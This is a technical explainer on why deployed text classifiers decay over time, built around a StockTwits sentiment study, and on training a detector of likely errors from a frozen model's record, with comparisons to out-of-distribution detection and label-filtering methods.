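# Training a detector of a classifier's future errors from the record of a frozen model

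## Why a deployed classifier gets later inputs wrong

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, or an investor's post as optimistic or pessimistic. Developers usually build one by collecting examples whose right answers they know and adjusting the program's numerical parameters until its answers mostly match. They then use it on inputs that arrive later. This works as long as the later inputs resemble the earlier ones, but the resemblance tends to fade over months and years, and the classifier makes more mistakes.

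Developers usually respond to a classifier's errors on later inputs by retraining it on newer data. They can also predict the errors, either instead of retraining or alongside it. To do this, they freeze the classifier's parameters, run it on labelled samples from later periods and record which ones it gets wrong. A second model, the detector, learns from that record to flag future inputs that the classifier will probably get wrong, and another method then handles those inputs. Guo, Hu and Yang (2023) proposed the procedure in this form for posts about the stock market, in *Predict the Future from the Past?* They had first measured how much performance classifiers of such posts lose from one month to the next, and the case for a detector starts from those measurements.

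### Training on one month, answering in the next

M_t is a classifier trained on data up to month t. At the end of January, none of February's posts are available for training, so the January model has to classify them. Guo and colleagues call samples from month t in-sample and samples from month t+1 out-of-sample. Although "in-sample" often means the training examples themselves, both kinds of test sample in this study are posts not used in training, so a gap between the two scores reflects the passage of time rather than memorisation of the training posts. Earlier work on financial sentiment mostly split its data at random, which mixes the months together and hides any such gap.

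What changes between months is the joint distribution of inputs X and right labels Y, and it can change in several ways.

Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, while the right label for any given input stays the same. Suppose a run of biotech listings fills an investors' site with posts about clinical trials. A cheerful post about trial results is as optimistic as it would have been a year earlier, but the classifier has had little practice with the vocabulary. Semantic shift is the appearance of new classes. If the site lets users tag posts "neutral", a classifier with only two possible answers gets every neutral post wrong. (Linguists use the same phrase for a word that changes its meaning, which is a different thing.)

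Concept shift is a change in the right label for the same input. For example, "Tesla reports tonight" may come mostly from optimists during a rally and mostly from pessimists during a slump. Outside finance, *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a British word for ham that became a political insult.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, add label shift, a change in how common each class is, and note that the forms seldom occur alone. Label shift can distort the scores people use to judge decay, as one of the measurements below shows.

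### The StockTwits study

StockTwits is a social network for investors, who can tag their own posts bullish if they expect a price to rise or bearish if they expect it to fall. Guo and colleagues collected the posts from January 2014 to December 2016 and kept the 418,893 that had a tag. They needed no annotators, because the posts had been labeled by their writers, who knew best what they meant. Bullish posts outnumbered bearish ones in every month, though the ratio varied.

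Among posts that mention Tesla, the proportion that were bullish tended to be higher in months when the company's stock return was higher, with a Spearman correlation of 0.459. For Apple, the correlation was 0.397. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1.) The probable label of a post containing "Tesla" therefore depended on the month, which is concept shift at the level of a single word.

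The researchers divided the posts into 36 monthly sets and randomly split each into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. For every month but the last, they trained a classifier and tested it on that month and the next, which gives 35 comparisons. The classifiers ranged from logistic regression on word counts to BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018 that developers can fine-tune (train further) for a particular task. The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of posts assigned to a class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's posts that the classifier finds).

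The paper compares three ways of keeping the model up to date. The first trains a new model each month on all the data so far. The second trains a new model each month on only the newest month's data. The third continues training the previous month's model on the newest month's data. The table below gives the averages for BERT over the 35 comparisons, and the scores in its first two score columns are averaged over the two classes.

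| Way of updating BERT | F1, same month | F1, next month | Drop | Drop, bullish posts | Drop, bearish posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data so far | 67.4 | 66.2 | 1.19 | 0.43 | 1.95 |
| Newest month only | 72.5 | 67.8 | 4.70 | 1.13 | 8.27 |
| Continued training | 79.1 | 75.8 | 3.31 | 0.95 | 5.67 |

Every fine-tuned model in the study performed worse in the following month, however the researchers updated it. The decline was mainly on bearish posts, the minority class. With training on the newest month only, F1 on bearish posts fell from 53.5 to 45.2, while F1 on bullish posts fell by about a point. The scarcity of bearish examples explains only a little of this. When Guo and colleagues repeated bearish posts until the two classes were equal in number, the bearish drop for that strategy shrank from 8.27 to 7.07.

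Continued training beats training on all the data by almost ten points on the next-month score, which is the score a user gets. Guo and colleagues read the table as a trade-off, in which continued training gives the best same-month scores but generalises poorly and training on all the data is the most robust. That reading puts too much weight on how far scores drop from one month to the next, since training on all the data drops less but starts from a lower score.

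The order of the other two strategies varies with the model. With an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word, training on all the data gave a next-month score of 71.0, against 62.2 for training on the newest month alone. With BERT, training on the newest month alone was slightly better. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) offers some theory for why no single rule is always best. It treats the change from period to period as random and derives how heavily to weight each past period in training. If each period has so few samples that sampling noise outweighs the real change, it is best to pool all the data. If the change outweighs the noise, recent data should get more weight. Depending on how successive changes are related, the weight should either concentrate on the newest period or fade exponentially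 with age.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, fine-tuned a larger model, the open language model Llama-3.1-8B, to classify the root causes of software vulnerabilities. With the same number of labelled examples, the model was on average 2.63 percentage points more accurate in the following year when all the examples came from the most recent year than when they came from all earlier years.

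### Does the shift cause the drop?

To connect the lost points to the changing market, Guo and colleagues needed a number for how far two consecutive months differ. For each token v (a word or piece of a word) they estimated the chance that a post containing it is bullish or bearish, once in month t and once in month t+1. They compared the two estimates with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and added up the results, weighting each token by its frequency in month t:

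shift(t, t+1) = Σ_v p_t(v) · KL( p_t(y|v), p_{t+1}(y|v) )

For BERT, the Spearman correlation between this quantity and the drop in F1 was 0.385, with a p-value of 0.020. It was 0.345 for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and 0.281 for FinBERT, a version pretrained on financial text, where the p-value of 0.096 is above the customary threshold of 0.05. Months with more shift tended to have larger drops, but most of the month-to-month variation in the drop has some other source. A token that first appears in month t+1 adds nothing to the formula because its frequency in month t was zero, so the correlation reflects words whose associations changed and leaves out new words.

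The first of these has a plausible mechanism. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the posts and listed the 30 words with the largest coefficients. Some of these words, such as "bulls", "bears" and "dump", describe the market's mood, but many do not, including "kellogg" and "caterpillar". A classifier that has learned to associate a company's name with optimism will do well until investors change their minds about the company. It will then misclassify posts that look just like the ones it was trained on.

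GPT-3.5, then a leading large language model, was the exception to the decay. With two labelled examples in its prompt and no further training, its score rose slightly, from 66.4 in the same month to 67.5 in the next, well short of what BERT achieved with continued training. As Guo and colleagues note, GPT-3.5's training text covered the years of the study, so the "future" posts may not have come after its training data.

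### How far the pattern holds

The losses in the table are modest, but they cover only one month, and losses can be much larger over longer gaps. An appendix to *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracks a BERT classifier that predicts which Stack Exchange questions will attract readers, using data from July 2024 to July 2025. It measures performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. A classifier trained once started at about 0.76 and was below 0.45 after 52 weeks. Scoring worse than guessing suggests that some of the cues that had marked popular questions had come to mark unpopular ones. Retraining every 13 weeks on all the data so far mostly kept the score between 0.65 and 0.70, with a jump to around 0.80 at each retraining and a decline afterwards.

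Security is an even harder setting for classifiers, because attackers change their software on purpose. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of malicious Android apps on samples from 2013. One common type of model, using features of the apps' code and declared permissions, scored an F1 of 91.6 on apps from 2014, 40.3 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 35.7 on those from 2018 to 2025. Scores varied a great deal from year to year, and some models did no worse in the last period than in the middle one, so performance does not simply decline with time. The model's ROC-AUC held up better, going from 0.98 to 0.82 and then 0.84, which means it could still rank malicious apps above harmless ones fairly well in the later periods, when its yes-or-no classifications were unreliable.

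Performance declines least on tasks whose cues hardly change over time. Holzinger and Colletti trained many kinds of network on three collections, each spanning a decade or more. Most networks that sorted scientific abstracts into seven subject areas lost only about 0.03 of ROC-AUC on later years. Another task was to tell male from female students in American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. The larger convolutional networks, which are built to pick out local visual detail, lost almost 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. A small, plain network lost 7.1 points, but it started at about 69% accuracy, compared with 93% for the larger networks. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate within a period, such as details of hair and clothing, are often the first to go out of date.

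Results from newer and larger language models are more mixed, but they don't overturn this account. Thomas and colleagues trained separate language models on single years of web text and found that prediction error grew smoothly with the gap between the training year and the test year, and grew faster when the test year came later. But when they ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated benchmarks, its scores fell over the years on predicting scientific citations and rose on questions about the news. A model trained on text from nearly every period the test covers can score worse on some years than others for reasons that have little to do with the age of its training data.

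A classifier's F1 on a class can also fall because the class has become rarer, even if the classifier catches the same share of it. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested how well 20 language models detected hate speech in Reddit posts, year by year. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 76 for posts from 2017 to 60 for posts from 2022, although its training data ran to October 2023. Much of this drop is due to label shift, a change in how common each class is. Another model apparently labelled every post harmless, and its scores can be used to estimate that hateful posts made up about half of the sample in 2017 and about three in ten in 2022. Given those proportions, GPT-4o's scores are consistent with it catching about four in five hateful posts in both years, while its false alarm rate on harmless posts rose only from about 31% to 36%.

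So the size of the decay depends on the task, the gap and the measure, and for a classifier with a fixed training period it can be large. Frequent retraining limits the damage. It cannot remove it, because even the newest model has to answer for a period from which it has no data. Guo and colleagues' procedure accepts that some of those answers will be wrong and tries to find them in advance:

1. Run a frozen model on labelled samples from later periods and record which ones it gets wrong.
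2. Give each sample a correctness label, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, keeping only the samples that a model trained up to that later period classifies correctly.
3. Train the detector on these labels, so that it scores how likely the classifier is to err on an input.
4. Score each new input as it arrives, and flag it if the score passes a chosen threshold.
5. Leave unflagged inputs to the current model, the most recently updated classifier in service, and send flagged ones to a fallback, such as a combination of past models.

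## Choosing what to flag: unfamiliar inputs or likely errors

A detector can look for inputs that differ from the training data, on the theory that a classifier is unreliable on them, or for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, however ordinary they are. Guo and colleagues trained theirs on errors but called it an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a term usually used for detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The two kinds of input overlap less than the shared name suggests, and a detector can be good at finding one but bad at finding the other.

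### Two definitions

In most of the literature, an input is OOD if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) writes the task as a hypothesis test on a single sample. If P is the distribution of the training inputs, the detector has to choose, for each input x, between

H₀: x ~ P  and  H₁: x ~ Q, where Q is some other distribution.

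In practice, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score for an input x and declares x OOD if the score falls below a threshold. This definition uses neither the classifier's answer nor the correct label. The aim is still reliability, and unfamiliarity serves as a proxy for error because, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains, neural networks tend to do well on data from the training distribution and worse on other data.

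Unfamiliarity is a weak proxy for error under covariate shift, where the inputs change but their correct labels do not. A classifier trained on photographs may or may not recognise a cartoon dog, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the cartoon. Some hold that classifiers should handle all such inputs and that detectors should look only for new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that detectors should also flag some covariate shifts, because they produce inputs that the classifier should not answer. It concedes that no universal boundary separates these shifts from the ones a classifier should handle.

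Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, proposed to settle the matter by checking the classifier's answer. For a classifier f and a labelled test example (x, y), they define the target as

z = +1 if f(x) = y (accept)
z = −1 if f(x) ≠ y (reject).

The cartoon dog can then be +1 for one classifier and −1 for another. An input from a new class is always −1, because the classifier cannot give the right answer.

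| Input | Usual definition | Error definition |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, but misclassified | Accept | Flag |
| Shifted, but classified correctly | Flag (or accept, if only new classes count as OOD) | Accept |
| From a new class | Flag | Flag |

Concept shift matters a great deal for posts about stocks. The right label for "Tesla reports tonight" can change while the text remains familiar. The text alone then gives no reason to flag the post, but under the error definition, the detector should catch it. New classes never arise in the StockTwits data, where every post is either bullish or bearish.

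### Softmax confidence against newer scores

Averly and Chao tested their definition on six ready-made classifiers of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used three sorts of images. The first were ordinary ImageNet photographs. The second showed the same classes in photographs gathered about a decade later, in sketches, in artistic renditions such as cartoons and sculptures, and in photographs chosen because they fool a classifier. The third came from eight collections of other classes.

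They compared five scores that work on a trained classifier without retraining it. The simplest is softmax confidence, the largest of the probabilities that the classifier computes from its raw outputs. Two newer scores, maximum logit and energy, use the raw outputs directly. ViM adds information from the network's internal features, and GradNorm uses gradients, which measure how the classifier's loss would respond to small changes in its parameters.

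For each score, Averly and Chao set the threshold so that 95% of the correctly classified ImageNet photographs passed. The table below shows what percentage of the images that should have been rejected also passed for a standard classifier called ResNet-50, so lower is better.

| Score | Misclassified ImageNet photographs | New classes: textures | New classes: plants and animals |
|---|---|---|---|
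| Softmax confidence | 61.7 | 45.1 | 29.6 |
| Maximum logit | 70.7 | 36.3 | 26.8 |
| Energy | 74.9 | 37.8 | 32.5 |
| ViM | 78.7 | 9.1 | 55.5 |
| GradNorm | 89.6 | 29.3 | 23.7 |

Softmax confidence was the best of the five methods at catching misclassified familiar photographs, for all six classifiers. It was also generally the best at separating right answers from wrong ones on shifted images. No method was best overall at detecting new classes, and ViM ranked first on one of the two collections in the table and last on the other. Averly and Chao find softmax confidence's success unsurprising, since training a classifier amounts to tuning the softmax probabilities to avoid misclassification.

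Softmax confidence, the best of the five, still misses most errors. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 239 of 1,000 ordinary photographs. At this threshold, softmax confidence flags about 130 photographs, of which about 92 are errors, and misses nearly 150 other errors.

The photographs gathered a decade later are the closest match to what an ageing classifier would face. A softmax confidence threshold that accepts 95% of all the original photographs also accepts 93.9% of the later ones. If the later photographs count as OOD, softmax confidence is therefore almost useless for detecting them by the usual definition. It is still useful for detecting errors. ResNet-50 misclassifies 27.6% of the later photographs, and the threshold in the table flags about 40% of those errors but only 6% of the correct answers.

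The choice of target also changes how strict a detector can be. OOD benchmarks usually set the threshold so that 95% of all familiar images pass, including the misclassified ones. Misclassified images tend to have low confidence, so letting them pass requires a lenient threshold. When Averly and Chao set the threshold using only the correctly classified images, the share of unfamiliar scenes that softmax confidence failed to flag fell from 72% to 49%.

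### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had already made a similar case for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and call detecting all other inputs "out-of-model-scope" detection. They object to the usual definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs partly because it gives no clear point at which an input becomes OOD. When they brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any cutoff for calling the brightened images OOD would be arbitrary, whereas there is a definite answer to whether the network classified a particular image correctly.

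Their main experiment paired three image collections with nine OOD sets each. Three of the nine held new classes, three held blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three held adversarial attacks (images altered to fool a network). Testing every pairing on two network designs gave 54 scenarios. The researchers first simulated a flawless OOD detector, using their knowledge of which set each image came from, and measured its recall, the share of the network's errors it caught. Even on new classes, the median recall over 18 scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed more on the other two kinds of OOD set, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

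Those recall figures depend on how common OOD inputs are in the test, and OOD inputs can be far rarer outside a benchmark. Suppose a classifier with 93.7% accuracy on familiar images receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 belong to new classes. It gets those 100 wrong, along with about 624 of the 9,900 familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch about one in seven of these errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors (detectors that run alongside a network) in pairs across the 54 scenarios, once by how well they found OOD images and once by how well they found errors. The rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws boxes around the internal features of the training images and flags whatever falls outside them, was clearly the best at catching a high share of the errors, but the OOD comparison did not show this. A developer who picks a monitor from an OOD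 leaderboard may therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) similarly cites several studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection generally did worse at detecting failures.

The error definition also changes which inputs a monitor should learn to treat as normal. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Those images are familiar, so they belong in the monitor's training set under the usual definition, but the error definition excludes them because the network gets them wrong. When Guérin and colleagues left out misclassified training images, the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

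### Advantages of the usual definition

Under the usual definition, developers need no record of errors. They can fit an OOD detector to the training data alone and use it from the day the classifier goes into service, whereas to train a detector on errors they must wait for labelled samples from later periods. One set of OOD labels can also serve any number of models trained on the same data. Guérin and colleagues note that a different network will probably have a different scope, and hence a different ideal monitor. Correctness labels describe only one model, so a firm that updates its classifier every month has to keep producing new ones.

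A more serious difficulty for the error definition is that a record of past errors has no examples of new kinds of error. If investors begin tagging posts "neutral" next month, a record made before then will contain no posts with that tag. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might still flag them.

That chance depends on the method. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that it is often poor. They keep the usual definition and argue that the standard detectors fail to meet it. These detectors rely on a classifier trained only to tell its own classes apart. Some measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose. Neither quantity is the probability that the input comes from another distribution.

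Their experiments show both kinds of failure. The researchers trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, so a standard feature-based score did barely better than guessing, with a ROC-AUC of 0.537. Uncertainty-based scores tend to flag familiar photographs that show several objects, because more than one label fits, and they miss unfamiliar images that the network confidently misclassifies. When these scores accepted 95% of the familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images, averaged over 14 ImageNet networks and several OOD collections.

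### Does the argument apply to a detector trained on errors?

A detector trained on correctness labels learns to predict whether the classifier will err. That is what its user wants to know, so the central criticism, that a detector predicts something else, does not apply. Some of the failures that Li, Lu and colleagues report may also be harmless if the aim is to catch errors. They fine-tuned the language model BART on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Uncertainty scores then failed to flag over 95% of the pairs from SNLI, an older collection. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART may well have classified many of those pairs correctly, and an error detector should not flag those.

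The objection about features does apply, at least to a detector that reads the classifier's own internal features, as the one in the StockTwits study does. If a post that the classifier gets right and a post that it gets wrong produce the same features, the detector cannot separate them, however many labelled examples it is trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues estimated the size of this problem with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled features of both familiar and OOD images. A detector trained on errors is similar because it also learns from examples of what it should catch. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's ROC-AUC on a hard benchmark was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A non-linear detector could do somewhat better on the same features.

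A detector trained on past examples may also fail on new kinds of input. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, and added a third class, "OOD", whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since these resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The researchers call such an extra class the most natural fix, but only if its examples represent later inputs. Likewise, a detector trained on past errors can work if next month's errors resemble those of the past few months, but it offers little protection against a kind of error that has never occurred.

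Developers can flag both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors by using two scores. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) score every input for familiarity and for how likely the classifier is to be right, and accept the classifier's answer only if both scores pass their thresholds. On a standard image benchmark, pairs of scores did better than single ones. Part of this advantage comes from one of their main measures, which takes the best result over all pairs of thresholds, so a pair can never do worse than either score alone. The gain was notable when the OOD images were very different from the training data but marginal when they were similar. Gradual change from month to month probably resembles the latter, harder case.

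### An error predictor under another name

Guo and colleagues' labels mark whether a sample was classified correctly, not how far it lies from the training data. They are Averly and Chao's target with 0 and 1 in place of +1 and −1, applied only to samples that the later model classifies correctly. The "OOD detector" here is therefore an error predictor. Error predictors already existed under other names, for instance in selective question answering, where a system may decline to answer.

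Guo and colleagues found that performance dropped more in months with more distribution shift, and inferred that out-of-distribution samples caused the drops. But the correlation was modest, and BERT with continued training was already about 21 points short of a perfect F1 in the earlier month and lost only about three more in the next. Many of the later posts it got wrong may have been no more unfamiliar than those it got wrong in the earlier month.

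Recent OOD methods for data that change over time still define OOD by the distribution an input comes from. *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) treats incoming data as a mixture of familiar inputs, covariate-shifted inputs and inputs from new classes. The classifier should label the shifted inputs correctly, and the detector should reject only the new classes. To keep both stable, the method penalises changes in the classifier's confidence from one period to the next during training. On yearbook portraits and on photographs from ten successive periods, its classifier was mostly more accurate on noisy images than that of the method it extends, but results for detecting new classes were mixed. It brought no benefit when the "periods" were unrelated image collections.

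*T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) applies the same idea to images with captions, using CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. The set of known classes stays fixed while their appearance drifts, and anything outside the set is OOD. With CLEAR100 photographs as familiar data and images from another collection, COCO, as OOD, the method failed to flag 17.4% of the OOD images at an early time step and 20.5% at a late one. The method it builds on failed to flag 41.5% and 46.7%.

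In both studies, only the images of familiar classes change over time, and the OOD images come from separate collections. Neither study counts a misclassified image from a familiar class as a case to detect. T-QPM's 20.5% therefore doesn't indicate how many of an ageing classifier's errors it would miss, and StockTwits has no new classes for either method to detect.

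## Making the labels from a frozen model's record

StockTwits posts don't come with labels for whether a classifier will get them wrong, so Guo and colleagues made the labels by comparing the answers of classifiers trained in different months. The labeling rule is short, and most of the decisions are about which posts to apply it to. Those decisions largely determine what the detector can learn.

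### The labelling rule

Take a classifier M_i, trained on data up to month i, and a tagged post (x_j, y_j) from a later month j. A second classifier, M_j, has trained on data up to month j. Guo and colleagues keep the post only if M_j classifies it correctly, a condition known here as the later-model filter. They then run the frozen M_i on the post and assign a correctness label:

label(M_i, x_j) = 0 if M_i(x_j) = y_j
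label(M_i, x_j) = 1 if M_i(x_j) ≠ y_j

Suppose an investor writes "Tesla reports tonight" in April and tags the post bearish. April's model predicts "bearish", so the post passes the filter. January's model, trained during a rally, predicts "bullish", so the post gets a 1 for that model. If March's model predicts "bearish", the post gets a 0 for that model. The record therefore has to store which model each label refers to.

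The full procedure repeats this for every earlier model and every later month within a window of w months. T is the number of months in the record, and D_j is a set of tagged posts from month j that no classifier has trained on.

```
training_set = empty
for i = 1 to T-1:
    for j = i+1 to min(i+w, T):
        for each (x, y) in D_j:
            if M_j(x) != y:
                skip this post              # later-model filter
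            if M_i(x) == y: label = 0
            else:           label = 1
            add (M_i, x, label) to training_set
```

For the model of month t, Guo and colleagues used data from "within three months starting from t". If that count includes month t, w is 2; otherwise it is 3. They built the detector on the 18 months from January 2014 to June 2015, which gives 33 pairs of model and month if w is 2 and 48 if w is 3. Month t itself could add only zeros, because the earlier and later models would be the same, so every post that passed the filter would also count as correctly classified.

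Developers can keep the record in a grid like the one Holzinger and Colletti use to measure decay, with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each evaluation period. The diagonal holds each model's results on held-out data from the period it was trained on. If each cell stores the individual answers and not just a score, developers can make the labels for M_i in month j by comparing cell (i, j) with the diagonal cell in the same column.

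### Keeping the later model away from its own training posts

Guo and colleagues again split each month's posts into three parts at a ratio of 7:1.5:1.5. The first was for training and the last for testing. They had previously used the middle part for validation, but now used it to train the detector and the autoregressive model that serves as its fallback. Months averaged about 11,600 posts, so the middle part held about 1,700.

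The separate share matters because M_j was trained on month j, and a network that trains for long enough learns to reproduce its training labels, even the wrong ones. Any post from month j is a fair test of the earlier model, which was not trained on that month.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured how completely this happens. They fine-tuned two image networks for 40 epochs (passes through the data) on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabeled 40.2% of the images. By the end, the networks predicted at least 99% of the wrong labels. Comparing predictions with labels, as the later-model filter does, caught 1% of the wrong labels with one network and none with the other.

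If M_j were used to filter its own training posts, its answers would match almost all of their tags, so the filter would remove almost nothing and posts with wrong tags would pass. The earlier model was not trained on those tags, so its answers would often differ from the wrong ones, and these sensible answers would be labeled 1.

Developers can check for this by comparing the share of posts that the filter removes with M_j's error rate on held-out posts from the same month. The two should be about equal. With two classes, every error lowers both F1 scores, so the error rate can be calculated from the two scores. The average scores in the StockTwits study imply that BERT with continued training misclassified about 11.5% of held-out posts from the same month and 13% of those from the next. A filter that removed only 1% of the posts would suggest that M_j had already trained on them.

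Holding posts back leaves the classifier with less training data, and the detector still gets few examples of errors. If about 1,500 of the 1,700 posts pass the filter and 6% or 7% of those are labeled 1, each pair of model and month supplies only about 100 errors.

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, ran into this shortage with image classifiers. They compared training an error predictor on the classifier's own training images with training it on a held-out tenth of them. They scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve for errors, on a scale of 0 to 100. On MNIST, a set of easy handwritten digits, using held-out images lowered one predictor's score from 57.3 to 33.4, because an accurate classifier makes very few errors on a small held-out set. On CIFAR-100, a harder set on which the classifier made far more errors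 on held-out images than on its training images, the score rose slightly, from 73.7 to 73.9. Developers should therefore consider the expected number of errors as well as the number of samples when deciding how much data to hold back.

A method from research on faster training could reduce the amount of data held back. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) also needed a model to judge samples it had not trained on. In one version, they split the training set into halves, trained a small model on each half and used each model to judge the other half. A developer could build the later-model filter the same way. Two extra models would judge all of a month's posts except the test share, and the classifier in service could still train on those posts. Each extra model would have less training data, so it would probably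 make more mistakes and remove more posts.

Li, Fan and colleagues propose a check for cases where only a fully trained model and its training set are available. It identifies which parameters each example would change if training continued, and compares this pattern with the typical pattern for each class. On the same noisy labels, the check found 72% of the wrong labels with one network and 61% with the other, and at least 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Because the check is designed to find wrong labels, it would not replace the filter for correctly tagged posts that are hard to classify.

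### Positive flips, negative flips and discarded posts

Two models can each be right or wrong on a post, which gives four possible outcomes. Two of these have names from research on replacing one model with another. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call a sample a positive flip if the old model gets it wrong and the new one gets it right, and a negative flip if the reverse happens. They wanted to reduce negative flips because people notice when an update to their photo software makes mistakes that the old version did not. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses both terms in the same sense.

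The labelling procedure labels positive flips as 1 and samples that both models classify correctly as 0. The filter discards everything else. The table below applies these rules to an invented set of 1,000 later posts.

| | Later model right | Later model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model right | 820 both right: label 0 | 30 negative flips: discarded | 850 |
| Earlier model wrong | 60 positive flips: label 1 | 90 both wrong: discarded | 150 |
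| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The filtered set has 880 posts, and 60 of them (6.8%) have the label 1. But the earlier model errs on 150 of the 1,000 posts (15%), so the filter has discarded 90 of those errors.

The detector therefore learns the chance that the earlier model is wrong on posts that the later model gets right. That is lower than the chance that it is wrong on any post, because the two models tend to fail on the same posts. In the example, the earlier model is wrong on 90 of the 120 posts that the later model misses. The overall error rate combines the two groups:

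0.88 × 6.8% + 0.12 × 75% = 15%

If the detector's scores match the frequencies in its training set, they will underestimate how often the classifier errs on incoming posts.

The invented share of 1s is realistic. The precision and recall that Guo and colleagues report for their detectors imply that 6–7% of the test labels were 1 for BERT and 3–4% for FinBERT.

The table also contains a useful identity. The difference between the two models' error rates equals the difference between their rates of positive and negative flips:

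error(M_i) − error(M_j) = positive flips − negative flips
15% − 12% = 6% − 3%

Two equally accurate models must therefore have as many positive flips as negative ones, and both numbers can be large. Yan and colleagues trained the same small network twice on the same ImageNet photographs and got error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%. Negative flips made up 6.44% of the test images and, by the identity, positive flips made up another 6.39%. If the second network were used as the "later" model, about 9% of the filtered images would get a 1, although no time had passed between the two. Some of the 1s in a monthly record must likewise come from chance differences between training runs.

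How developers update the classifier also affects the number of 1s. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, studied text classifiers that developers retrain as new labelled data arrives. Starting the new model from the old model's parameters produced fewer negative flips than starting from the pretrained model. Averaging the old and new parameters reduced negative flips by up to a factor of three without losing the gain in accuracy.

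A method that removes negative flips without changing accuracy must, by the identity, remove the same number of positive flips. Guo and colleagues used continued training in their detector experiments, so their record probably has fewer 1s than a record from equally accurate models trained from scratch. If a team switches between continued training and training from scratch, the share of 1s will probably change even if the market does not.

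### With or without the filter

The filter is meant to remove posts that no model could reasonably get right. If an investor clicks "bearish" by mistake on a cheerful post, the earlier model's "bullish" counts as an error, but a detector can learn nothing from it. The filter usually removes such a post because the later model answers "bullish" too. A model with newer data can avoid the remaining errors, so a better fallback has some chance of correcting them. Without the filter, the detector trains on all 150 errors in the example and on the same mixture of posts that it will be used on.

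The filter's benefit depends on how many labels are wrong. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, tested the same kind of filter on photographs of skin lesions. They deliberately switched some of the labels, then trained small classifiers on features from a fixed pretrained network. Their filter keeps an image for the next stage of training only if a simpler classifier's prediction matches the given label.

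When 40% of the labels were switched at random, two rounds of this filter raised the classifiers' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) from 45.4% to 51.9%. With the original labels, the filter lowered it from 68.4% to 66.0%. In a single pass with 40% of the labels switched, the filter discarded 47% of the correctly labelled images, and 18% of the images it kept had wrong labels. These experiments trained a classifier, not an error detector, but they suggest that the filter is worth using only when a fair number of labels are wrong. The StockTwits study gives no estimate of how many tags are wrong.

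The filter also removes the two classes unevenly. BERT with continued training scored an F1 of 93.1 on bullish posts from the same month but only 65.1 on bearish ones. If its errors were split equally between the two directions, the filter would remove about 7% of the bullish posts and a third of the bearish ones. Performance on bearish posts declined the most from month to month, so the filter removes many examples from the class where the detector is needed most.

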